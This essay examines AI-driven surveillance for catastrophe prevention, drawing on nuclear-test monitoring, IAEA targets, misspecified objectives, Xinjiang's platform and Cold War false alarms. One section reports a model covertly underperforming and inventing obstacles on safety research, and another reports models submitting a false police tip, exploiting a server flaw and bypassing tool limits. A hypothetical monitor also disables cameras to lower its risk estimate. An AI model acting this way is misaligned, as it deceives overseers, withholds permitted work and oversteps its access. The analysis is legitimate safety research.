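Simulated plots are the obvious substitute. They can show that a system is bad, but they are much weaker evidence that it is good, because the rule of three requires independent trials that resemble real plots. If testers generate 24,000 plots from 40 basic scenarios, and the system tends to catch or miss all the plots from a given scenario, they have in effect run about 40 trials. A perfect score would then be compatible with a miss rate of 7 per cent. The test would also cover only scenarios that the testers had thought of.

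Running the system would not fully reveal how often it makes mistakes. When police arrest someone before an attack, they often cannot know whether that person would have gone through with it, so some false alarms will look like successes. Misses are also hard to count, because an undetected plotter who lost interest or is still waiting leaves no attack to record. A decade with few or no attacks might mean that the system works, or that there were few plotters to catch.

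### Calibration and changing conditions

A system is well calibrated if 2 per cent of the cases to which it gives a 2 per cent probability are real threats. Any rule that compares a probability with a threshold depends on good calibration.

The AI gave the home brewer a 2 per cent chance of being a plotter. If all 8,000 plotters owned equipment like hers, that figure would be correct only if 400,000 people in the world owned it. If 40 million people did, the correct figure would be 0.02 per cent, far below the system's 1 per cent threshold for flagging someone.

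Developers can easily overestimate the chance that someone is a plotter, because they need examples of plots for training and may include far more of them than exist in ordinary life. If software trained on equal numbers of plotters and innocent people gives somebody a score of 99 per cent, a plotter is 99 times as likely as an innocent person to produce that evidence. In a population with one plotter per million, the probability that this person is a plotter is only about one in 10,000. Developers can easily correct the score if they know the base rate, but one in a million is only a figure that Bostrom finds plausible.

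Checking very small probabilities takes an enormous number of cases. If a system gives each of ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of being a plotter, about ten of them should be plotters, and testers would have to find them all to check the estimate.

Even a well-calibrated system can become less accurate when the world changes. If home genetic engineering became a popular hobby and the false-alarm rate doubled to 0.2 per cent, the system would raise another eight million false alarms a year without any increase in danger. If the system deterred nine-tenths of plotters, its flags would become less reliable, and only about one in 10,000 would be correct. Plotters can also learn what attracts attention and avoid it, in which case the detection rate for past plots will overstate the rate for future ones.

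### The nuclear-test-ban network

The network that monitors the world for nuclear tests has decades of data on its mistakes. The preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs it, although the treaty is not yet in force. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the 321 planned stations had been certified by the end of 2025. The stations record seismic waves, sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and radioactive particles and gases.

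Software groups signals from several stations into possible events, each with a time, a place and a magnitude. Analysts then discard false events, correct others and search for any that the software missed. Nearly all real events are earthquakes or other disturbances unrelated to nuclear testing, so a false event does not amount to a false report of a nuclear test. But the analysts' corrections show how often the software reports events that didn't happen.

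Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, examined 587,407 events from the network's first automatic list, covering October 2013 to November 2023. Only 41.63 per cent matched an event that analysts had confirmed. One reason for the low match rate is that the software considers the stations that detected a signal and ignores those that did not. If a nearby station should have recorded an earthquake of the reported size but recorded nothing, an analyst takes this as evidence that the earthquake never happened.

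Cohen and colleagues built the same reasoning into classifiers and tested them on a year of data held out from training. Set to keep 95 per cent of real events, the best classifier rejected 71.7 per cent of the false ones, while a simple baseline rejected 30.2 per cent. At the ten-year ratio of real to false events, 1,000 candidates would include about 416 real ones. The best classifier would pass on 395 of these, along with 165 false events, raising the real share from 42 to about 70 per cent. It would also reject 21 real events, which is a more serious mistake than passing on false ones when a real event could be a bomb.

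The study also shows poor calibration in practice. Its models of how likely each station was to detect an event were based on events that analysts had confirmed. On the raw automatic list, they predicted too many detections, probably because that list contains many more cases in which stations recorded nothing. Cohen and colleagues left an event's location out of the final classifier's inputs, even though it might have improved the predictions, because a country that knew which places the classifier tended to dismiss could have chosen one for a secret test.

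The automatic system also misses real events. In *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre Seismic Event Bulletins*, Ali and Alamneh found that analysts added about 17 per cent of the events in the final bulletin by searching for ones the software had missed. Most of these were below magnitude 4.

CTBTO has developed a program called NET-VISA to reduce both false alarms and misses. For each possible event, it uses Bayes' rule to compare how probable the recorded signals would be if the event had happened and if it had not. It is trained on analysts' earlier decisions. Between July 2018 and July 2019, NET-VISA found 86 per cent of the events in the final bulletin, while the older software found 70 per cent. The share of false events fell much less, with 53 per cent of NET-VISA's list missing from the bulletin, compared with 56 per cent of the older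 software's list.

Analysts have used NET-VISA since January 2018 as an extra search tool after reviewing the older software's list. In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA in the IDC bulletin production*, Ali, Qorbani and colleagues compared three periods of 1,200 days and credited the tool with a 4.6 per cent increase in analyst-confirmed events, or about seven a day. CTBTO reports that in 2025 the commission's technical working group approved replacing the older list with NET-VISA's as the analysts' starting point.

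When NET-VISA's developers chose how much recent data it should learn from, they counted a missed event as ten times as bad as a false one. With that ratio, the formula for acting gives a threshold probability of one in eleven. Such a modest ratio was acceptable because the system only prompts an analyst to look at some recordings, whereas the million-to-one ratio was for a system that restrains people.

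NET-VISA also uses a map of past earthquakes, which slightly lowers the score of events in places that are normally quiet. A government might choose such a place for a secret test, so the developers gave every location some chance of an event. The map barely affected the score of North Korea's 2013 nuclear test, because many stations had recorded the test clearly. The map could matter more when only a few stations record a faint signal.

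Even the analysts' bulletin is an imperfect standard. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) compared several systems on events in the western United States, a region with many small earthquakes and mining explosions. The bulletin contained almost no false events, but only 9 per cent of the real ones. An experimental program that worked directly from the recorded waves found 19.3 per cent, but about half of the events it reported were false. Most of the missing events were presumably far too small to matter for the treaty. But a test that treats the bulletin as the truth will not count events that both the analysts and the software missed.

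The network's record on nuclear explosions is short. CTBTO (2026) puts the network's detection limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, and notes that the network detected all six tests that North Korea has declared. With only six trials, a perfect record is statistically compatible with a miss rate as high as 39 per cent. Seismologists have much better grounds for confidence than those six tests, because they have used hundreds of thousands of earthquakes to measure which signals each station can detect. Nobody has a comparable supply of harmless events that resemble a plot to release a pathogen closely enough to test a monitoring system in the same way.

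Below the limit, people can see the same data and believe opposite things. In February 2026, US officials accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. One official put its magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denied the accusation. CTBTO first said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. Eleven days later, CTBTO (2026) added that it had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, but could not determine their cause with confidence from these data alone.

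JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) reports that the Norwegian institute NORSAR estimated the size of the disputed seismic events at 3 to 15 tonnes. An outside expert told NPR that nobody could really confirm or deny a test (Connecticut Public, 2026). If a small test and a natural tremor would produce such signals about equally often, then by Bayes' rule the signals don't change the odds that China conducted a test, and anyone who already suspected it will go on doing so. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides ways to investigate disputed events, but states cannot use them until it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications.

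### The IAEA's error targets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets target error rates in advance. Its safeguards glossary treats the search for diverted nuclear material as a statistical test. The IAEA generally sets the probability of a false alarm at a small value, such as 1 per cent, to limit the number of discrepancies that inspectors must investigate. When inspectors check a sample of items, the target probability of detection is usually 20, 50 or 90 per cent.

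These targets determine how much work inspectors have to do. Suppose a store has 1,000 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. A government would have to empty at least four to get 8 kg, the approximate amount from which the IAEA considers that somebody might make a bomb. By the agency's formula, inspectors need to check 55 containers for a 20 per cent chance of picking an empty one, 160 for 50 per cent, 438 for 90 per cent and 895 for 99.9875 per cent. The calculation assumes that they always recognise an empty container when they measure it.

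Plants that process plutonium in bulk are harder to check, because inspectors cannot simply count containers. The operator compares the amount that should be present with the amount measured, and some difference is normal. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent. If 800 kg passed through a plant between two stocktakings, the standard deviation of the difference would be 8 kg, the amount needed for a bomb.

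With a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent, the test would raise an alarm only when about 19 kg appeared to be missing. It would have about a 9 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg, and a 90 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 29 kg. The inspectors could improve their chances by accepting more false alarms, but each one would mean investigating a country that might have done nothing wrong. They also use cameras and seals so that they do not rely on the accounts alone.

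The IAEA's advisers proposed the original numerical goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the agency accepted them on that basis, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. A 90 per cent target is therefore a goal for inspectors under stated assumptions, not a record of how many real diversions they have caught.

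The targets also have little relevance to places inspectors do not know about. The agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the early 1990s. Listner, Canty and colleagues describe in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* how this failure led the agency to look beyond the sites governments declare. At undeclared sites, inspectors have no list of containers to sample from, so a detection probability must be based on guesses about what a government would build and what traces it would leave.

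Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA concluded that the nuclear material and facilities under its safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan remained in peaceful use that year. All three countries are widely understood to have nuclear weapons, but the conclusion can still be correct because it covers only the safeguarded items.

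## The objective: how a system that works as instructed can still do harm

A monitoring system could have good evidence and accurate software and still do great harm, because somebody has to decide what it should look for and achieve. They may choose the wrong rule. They may choose a sensible rule that the system applies through a poor proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. Or they may get both the rule and the proxy right, but the AI may not do what they told it to do.

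Suppose a government wants to stop people from making nerve agents at home. If it bans all private chemistry, the rule is wrong, and a perfect monitor will report every child with a chemistry set. If it bans only nerve agents but the software looks for people who buy solvents, the proxy is poor, because painters buy solvents too. If the software is instructed to check every purchase but skips a tenth of the records and marks them as checked, the AI's conduct is at fault.

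These faults need different remedies. Lawmakers can repeal a bad rule and engineers can look for a better measurement, but neither would help with an AI that does not follow its instructions. Making the AI more obedient would not fix a bad rule, and could make its effects worse. Police officers often overlook breaches of a law they think foolish, but an obedient AI would enforce it against everyone.

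In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger similarly distinguish an AI that does not share human values from one that misinterprets them, such as a machine that is told to maximise happiness and fills the universe with smiley faces. They also list an AI that faithfully serves a malevolent organisation, which would do harm without malfunctioning.

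### Optimising an incomplete objective

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out mathematically what happens when a machine pursues an objective that leaves out some of the things people value. Their model describes the world by L attributes, and people want more of each. In their example of a website that recommends content, the attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The machine's objective includes only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L.

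The attributes compete for limited resources, so once the machine has used everything available, it can increase one only by reducing another. It improves its score step by step, and it can keep doing so as long as it can reduce an attribute that the objective omits to increase one that the objective includes. So if the process settles, every omitted attribute has fallen to its lowest possible level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for any continuous objective that always rewards more of the attributes it includes. Weighting those attributes carefully does not prevent this.

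Whether this is a disaster depends on how much people mind the losses. If gains in one attribute could always make up for losses in another, people might end up no worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that welfare can fall arbitrarily low when gains can make up for losses only up to a point. For example, no amount of advertising revenue would make up for the complete collapse of the community.

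Suppose a monitoring system can move 100 units of resources among four goods (safety, research, travel and dissent). People's welfare is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts, so halving any good reduces welfare by the same amount, however little of it is left. The system's objective includes only safety, and it takes the resources it needs equally from the other three goods.

| Safety | Research, travel and dissent (each) | Welfare |
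|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 12.51 |
| 25 | 25 | 12.88 |
| 46 | 18 | 12.50 |
| 70 | 10 | 11.16 |
| 97 | 1 | 4.57 |
| 99.7 | 0.1 | −2.31 |

At first the monitor works as hoped. People had too little safety, and moving from 10 units to 25 makes them better off, so a trial that ended there would have looked like a complete success. By 46 units they are slightly worse off than before the monitor was switched on, and after that their welfare falls without limit while the monitor's score keeps rising.

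The result depends on assumptions that a real system might not meet. Some safety measures barely reduce other goods. Better ventilation, for instance, slows airborne disease without restricting anyone, and a monitor could help a lot before it ran out of such measures. Real systems also stop well short of the limit because they lack the power or ingenuity to reach it. The theorem is therefore more worrying for a very capable monitor with wide powers than for a program that sorts customs forms.

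Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is to make the machine leave the omitted attributes as they are, which works in the model but requires the machine to know what they are and how its actions affect them. The other is to let people correct the objective as they see the results, which can keep welfare rising if they do it often enough. In the example, a yearly review would be adequate if the monitor took five years to move from 25 units to 70, but not if it took a month.

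### A monitor told to minimise the probability of disaster

The most natural instruction for a global monitor is to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible. A monitor with no other objective might estimate the probability that somebody destroys civilisation this year at 1 per cent. If closing half the world's biology laboratories would lower the estimate to 0.9 per cent, it would close them. It would then ground most flights, because that would slow the spread of a pathogen and lower the estimate to 0.85 per cent. If some citizens were campaigning to limit the monitor's powers, it would ban their meetings, because their success might let more plotters through, even if the ban lowered the estimate only to 0.849 per cent.

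The monitor suppresses scientists, travellers and protesters because its objective gives their activities no value and each activity carries some small risk. Limiting the objective to "this year" also causes harm, because some of the closed laboratories were developing vaccines that would have reduced the risk in ten years' time.

Giving research, travel and dissent some weight in the objective would correct this only if the weights were very large. Banning the meetings reduced the probability of disaster by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. If the disaster would kill a billion people, the ban would save an expected 10,000 lives, so the system would still impose it unless the designers had valued those meetings at more than 10,000 lives a year. The threshold formula has the same problem, because high enough stakes outweigh any ordinary loss.

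Designers could instead forbid the monitor to restrict political meetings, whatever its estimates. That is probably the better protection for basic rights, though it would also shield a meeting where somebody is planning a real attack. The rule also protects only what the designers thought to list. A monitor that may not ban a meeting could still further its objective by closing the hall over a fire regulation.

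Nobody can observe the true probability of a catastrophe, so the monitor would have to reduce an estimate of it. If the estimate comes from the monitor's own records, the monitor can lower the estimate by collecting less evidence, for example by switching off a camera that might show a suspicious flask. To prevent this, a separate body would have to produce the estimate from data that the monitor could not alter.

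### Goertzel's goals for an AI Nanny

Goertzel did not give his AI Nanny, the guardian somewhat more intelligent than people, a single quantity to minimise. He gave it seven built-in goals:

- a strong inhibition against changing its goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its general intelligence
- a mandate to give up power, within 200 years, to an AI more intelligent than itself
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of useful resources
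- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to achieve its other goals
- a strong inhibition against actions with results that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance
- a mandate to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals

Goertzel calls this a simplified sketch, not a specification, so it would be unfair to treat every gap as a mistake. But anyone would want most of these from a powerful monitor, and it is useful to see how much each leaves unspecified.

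The list includes health and plenty but leaves out privacy, free movement and fair trials. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, these are omitted attributes. Their main protection is the inhibition against doing what a strong majority would oppose, which is weak protection for minorities. Ten million people are about an eighth of 1 per cent of humanity, so the AI Nanny could intern all of them if enough of the others did not object.

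The same clause gives poor protection even to majorities. In the comments on Althaus (2011), *LINK*, a post about Goertzel's proposal on the forum LessWrong, a user called jimrandomh pointed out that people's objections depend heavily on how an action is presented to them. An AI could present a plan favourably, or divide an objectionable plan into steps that each look innocent. Some plans would be too complicated for anyone to understand, let alone oppose. People might also come to trust the AI so much that they stopped objecting to anything.

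The mandate to prevent threatening technologies covers threats to the AI Nanny's goals, which are not quite the same as threats to people. It would cover an engineered pathogen, because the AI Nanny has to fight disease, but it could also cover strong encryption or any method of switching the AI Nanny off.

It also seems to conflict with the handover. The commenter jimrandomh observed that the more intelligent successor would itself be a threatening technology, and that somebody would have to research it and build prototypes. Another commenter, CarlShulman, suggested that Goertzel probably meant to stop only unauthorised or unsupervised work. That removes the contradiction, but it lets the outgoing system decide who may develop its replacement.

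The handover mandate has other gaps. It requires the successor to be more intelligent, but not to be safe or kind. "Within 200 years" should allow an early handover, yet Goertzel accepts that if people solved the problem after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, and he recommends patience. If nobody had solved it after 200 years, he suggests launching the AI Nanny again, so the deadline would not be binding. Richard_Kennaway, also commenting on LessWrong, compared this with Britain's income tax, which was introduced as a temporary measure in 1842 and which Parliament has renewed every year since.

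The two inhibitions against self-modification look more precise, but they put no number on "rapidly". If intelligence could be measured on a simple scale, a system that improved by 3 per cent a year would be about 370 times as intelligent after two centuries. Its goals could also change in effect while their wording stayed the same. Jimrandomh warned that an AI's values may drift as the world changes and as the definitions it uses to describe the world change. For example, if doctors came to regard ageing as a disease, the mandate to abolish disease would become far more ambitious.

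The clause requiring the AI Nanny to be open-minded toward intelligent, thoughtful people is supposed to catch all such mistakes, but someone must decide who qualifies. If the AI Nanny decides, it may listen only to people who share its interpretation. If almost anyone can persuade it, the clause becomes what jimrandomh called a security hole, because it is hard to make the system open to good corrections without also opening it to bad ones. He thought the clause might work with a small group of trusted advisers, provided that they kept their sanity and values into extreme old age.

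Goertzel admits that the AI Nanny might misinterpret this clause too, and then apply all the others with a closed mind. He calls this a tough problem with no perfect solution, but argues that the project only has to be better than the alternatives, and that people should get some experience with an AI Nanny before giving it too much power. That experience would be useful, but like a trial that ends at 25 units of safety, it could miss a flawed objective, because such an objective may do nothing but good until the system becomes powerful.

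### Would an AI Nanny be easier to align?

Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals people want it to. Goertzel proposed the AI Nanny partly because he thought it would be easier to align than the usual alternative, a friendly AI that rewrites itself until it is vastly more intelligent than people. The AI Nanny would stay roughly as its designers made it, while the friendly AI would have to keep its goals through every rewrite, which nobody knew how to ensure.

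The LessWrong commenters were mostly unconvinced. Vladimir_Nesov thought the AI Nanny would be even harder to build, since the usual difficulties apply and the designers also want one particular outcome. MinibearRex argued that anyone able to program such goals into a machine smarter than people must already have worked out how to state human morality. Jimrandomh thought capping an AI's intelligence was a sensible precaution during testing, but that giving a capped AI full control of the world would bring back most of the same dangers.

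Goertzel does remove one real problem, because a machine that never rewrites itself does not need a method for keeping its goals intact through the changes. But the ambiguities in his list all come from giving broad instructions to something with enormous power, not from self-modification. MinibearRex overstates the point, since plenty of useful machines work without a full account of morality, and a smoke alarm works without any. How much of morality a monitor's instructions must cover depends on what the monitor can do, and Goertzel's would control a worldwide force of robots.

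Progress in AI has changed the problem since 2011. The commenters imagined programmers writing goals directly into a machine. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and would seldom confuse happiness with pictures of smiley faces. But understanding an instruction does not settle questions on which people disagree, such as how much liberty to give up for safety. It also does not guarantee that the model will act on what it understands.

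Turchin tries to avoid the alignment problem by proposing an AI police built from narrow AI. Drawing on the writer Alex Mennen, he adds that an AI that does not improve itself should have goals that are easier to monitor, and should interpret those goals more as we do.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, give two reasons to doubt that this would last. They expect general AI to gain great power eventually, even if it develops slowly, and they conclude that humans and narrow AI could not control it by themselves. Enforcement would then need general AI that reliably shares human values, which Turchin hopes to do without. They also note that nobody has found a clear boundary between narrow and general AI. The AI police would therefore have trouble defining the research they were supposed to stop.

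Turchin recognises part of this dilemma. He writes that a world government that refuses to use more advanced AI may fail to foresee new dangers, while one that uses it will face the control problem again. He also says that his plan describes what a hypothetical rational agent would do and is not a recommendation. His reply is strongest if the monitor is needed for only a few years. Even then, it deals mainly with the danger of an AI that pursues its own goals. A narrow system can still do harm by enforcing a terrible rule, and one has already done so.

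### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, have used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to monitor Uyghurs and other Muslims. It combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and officials' home visits, and sends police the names of people to investigate. It is the best-documented case of a monitoring system that tied very broad criteria to mass detention.

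Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that officials use with the platform and reverse-engineered it with a security company's help. Its report, *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), found that the app directed officials' attention to 36 types of people, including those who seldom socialised with their neighbours, often avoided the front door or collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". The app treated 51 network tools as suspicious, among them WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. The platform also looked for people who used too much electricity, stayed abroad too long or used a phone registered to somebody else.

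Most of this required little intelligence. Human Rights Watch found that the platform appeared to rely on simple conditional rules. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, the police should investigate the driver.

According to a bulletin in the *China Cables*, leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week in June 2017. That was about one in 400 of the area's roughly ten million inhabitants. The authorities detained about two-thirds of the people flagged that week. They sent 15,683 to "education and training", the official term for the internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

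Another bulletin counted more than 1.8 million people in Xinjiang who used Zapya, an app for sharing files between phones, and told police to investigate about 40,000 of them individually. If officers could not rule out suspicion, they were to send the person for training. This reversed the usual burden of proof, and more accurate software would not have corrected that.

In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, whom the platform had flagged. It concluded that the authorities had detained the vast majority for lawful, non-violent behaviour. One woman's entry gave "links to sensitive countries" as the reason. She had received four calls from her sister's foreign number.

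The Chinese government rejects this account. Its embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", although experts the consortium consulted judged them authentic. The government describes the camps as vocational training centres that protect people from extremism, and in December 2019 Xinjiang's governor said that all the trainees had graduated. The embassy also said that the region had had no terrorist attacks for three years.

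Even if that last claim is true, it measures success only by whether attacks were prevented, as a monitor told only to prevent attacks would. It does not account for the lives of the people in the camps. It also does not show that the flags were accurate, since a government that locks up enough people may catch some real plotters by chance.

Outsiders cannot be certain which fault caused the harm. If officials sincerely wanted to find terrorists, electricity use and phone calls from abroad were very poor proxies. If they wanted to control a whole population and weaken its religion, the criteria served that purpose well, and the rule itself was the problem. Officials may also bear responsibility for how they used the system, because the documents show that the platform suggested names while officials chose the punishment. In either case, the harm did not require a machine with goals of its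 own. Turchin cites China's surveillance as a limited version of his AI police, and this part of it caused immense harm with a few simple rules.

### Current models that depart from their instructions

Even with a good rule and good measurements, designers would still need an AI that followed them. Two reports from late 2026 show how large language models, the most widely used kind of AI, sometimes fail to do so.

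OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a fault in its model GPT-6 Astra. Researchers noticed in August that when the model helped with research on AI safety, it added unnecessary requirements, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, they tested this with pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

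Open refusals explained little of the gap, which was still 5 percentage points without them. It was 4.7 points when the researchers also removed the cases in which the model's written reasoning stated an intention to hold back secretly. It fell to 0.75 points only when they removed every case in which the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Searching the reasoning for a plain decision to cheat would therefore have missed nearly all of the problem. OpenAI's own automated monitors did not flag the original sessions as misalignment, according to passages the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

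OpenAI found no evidence that the model was trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research as a strategy. Its simplest explanation is that the model is too cautious and underperforms on some tasks it treats as dubious instead of openly refusing them. Telling the model to be careful increased the gap by half. The gap had grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores. One of the automated graders scored covert underperformance somewhat higher than either refusing or finishing the job, although IT之家 reports that OpenAI could not establish whether this was the cause. If it was, the disobedience began as a proxy problem in training, because the grader's score stood in for good work.

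A monitoring AI would handle surveillance footage, accusations and dangerous biology, which could easily raise ethical doubts, and its designers would almost certainly tell it to be careful. In 0.25 per cent of the safety-related tasks in OpenAI's internal records, the model's reasoning showed that it had decided to help less without saying so. If an AI that reviewed eight million flags a year did this at the same rate, it would quietly neglect 20,000 of them. Officials would see closed cases and assume that somebody had investigated them properly.

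Those figures come from programming and research tasks, and nobody has shown that they apply to monitoring. Many monitors would also use simpler classifiers that do not reason in words. A model's ethical doubts can sometimes be useful, too. If the police in Xinjiang had used an AI that openly refused to report people for avoiding the front door, its refusal would have been a safeguard. The danger in OpenAI's case was that the model did not disclose its reluctance, so nobody could judge whether it was justified.

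OpenAI's method could help find the same fault in a monitor. Testers could give the monitor pairs of cases that differ only in whether the suspect supports or criticises the government, and compare how thoroughly it investigates each.

The other report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), concerns models that did too much. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the form for tips, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby. The page contained no description of a suspect, as Search Engine Journal notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic reads the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample content and was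 not trying to deceive anyone.

The model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Any list of prohibitions can fail by leaving something out, and this one failed partly because nobody had thought to forbid giving false evidence to the police.

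The tip went into the police department's spam records and never reached investigators. Officials did not explain why it was treated as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip after 72 days and told the police nine days later. The company said it had already ended the automated test and added another check for future ones, according to a police statement quoted by Hindustan Times in *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. A monitoring system that accepted public tips would need its own defence against false tips like this one, because an unrelated AI could send thousands of them without anyone intending it.

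In other cases the instructions were clear. The same model was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Most of the incidents were examples of what Anthropic calls persistence. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes this as working around a restriction instead of stopping when a task cannot be completed. One model found a flaw in a university's server and used it to run commands and finish its calculations. Several used free link-shortening services to get around limits that Anthropic had placed on their web tools to protect against attacks.

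Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal, and the incidents occurred in tests and internal work, not in attempts to run a monitor. The report describes selected incidents and gives no overall failure rate, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a monitoring AI would behave this way. It does show that a model can override a limit while pursuing an ordinary goal. A monitor's goal would be to finish an investigation, and the limit might be a locked medical record or the need for a warrant. Designers would be unwise to rely on written instructions for such limits when they could withhold the access altogether.

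## From alarm to action: automatic responses and escalation between states

A false alarm becomes a disaster when the response is fast, forceful and impossible to call back. The home brewer's false alarm did her little harm because an officer could ask to see the flask before anyone came to her door. If the system had sent an armed drone within seconds of flagging her, the same mistake would have killed her.

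Nuclear missiles are the extreme case. NTI, a US non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, points out that nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. The United States and the Soviet Union both built computerised warning systems so that their leaders could fire before enemy missiles landed. The false alarms from those systems are the best record of what happens when a monitor is wrong and a devastating response is ready. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* gives a training exercise, the weather and a malfunction as examples of things a state might mistake for an attack. Something close to each has already caused a serious alarm.

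Around 1980, the US missile warning system used infrared satellites to detect launches and radars to track the missiles in flight. When something looked suspicious, duty officers held a "missile display conference". *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), records 78 such conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979, plus 1,544 routine ones. If the threat still seemed possible, more senior people joined a "threat assessment conference", which happened four times in 1979 and 1980. The last stage was a "missile attack conference" with the president, which nobody had ever called.

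### A simulated attack, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a display at NORAD, the US–Canadian command responsible for missile warning, falsely showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. GAO, the auditor for the US Congress, found in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that simulated test data had entered the live warning computers. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests but had not received the money. After the incident, it got a separate test site, which cost $16 million.

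Ten fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a set of White House papers, includes the explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown sent to President Jimmy Carter. The satellites and radars were working normally and detected no missiles. Some of their data bypassed NORAD's computers and went to the other command posts, so officers there noticed the contradiction within a minute. Brown wrote that they had dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

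A difference of a few minutes could have mattered. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA. According to Gates, a military assistant woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A third call cancelled the alarm one minute before Brzezinski planned to phone Carter. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and three phone calls are hard to fit into Brown's six minutes, so the details may be wrong.

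Brown told Carter that the incident was reassuring overall, because people had caught the error and no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. In March 1980 NORAD's commander wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition, but a different part of the system failed less than three months later.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD said by telephone that it had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller ordered the bomber crews to start their engines. The screen cleared and then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's screens showed an attack too.

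NORAD tested its communication lines by continually sending messages to the other command posts. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what their computer was sending.

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognised the mistake within minutes. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The last two clues were lucky, because if the fault had put the same plausible attack on every screen, as the simulation had in November, officers would have had only the sensor data to show that it was false.

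Land-based missiles would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines much less. The bomber crews therefore had to prepare at once, but starting their engines did not commit anyone to an attack. They shut the engines down when the alarm proved false.

Other precautions took longer to stop. A Pentagon officer called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under standing procedures, the conference caused the airborne command post in the Pacific to prepare for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours.

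Three days later engineers ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack warning reappeared. Bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of the test messages and added a display of outgoing warnings. Brown later told Carter that nobody could get the suspect chip to fail again. In 1985 GAO told Congress that NORAD had addressed the causes of its false reports, but that the reports had not stopped.

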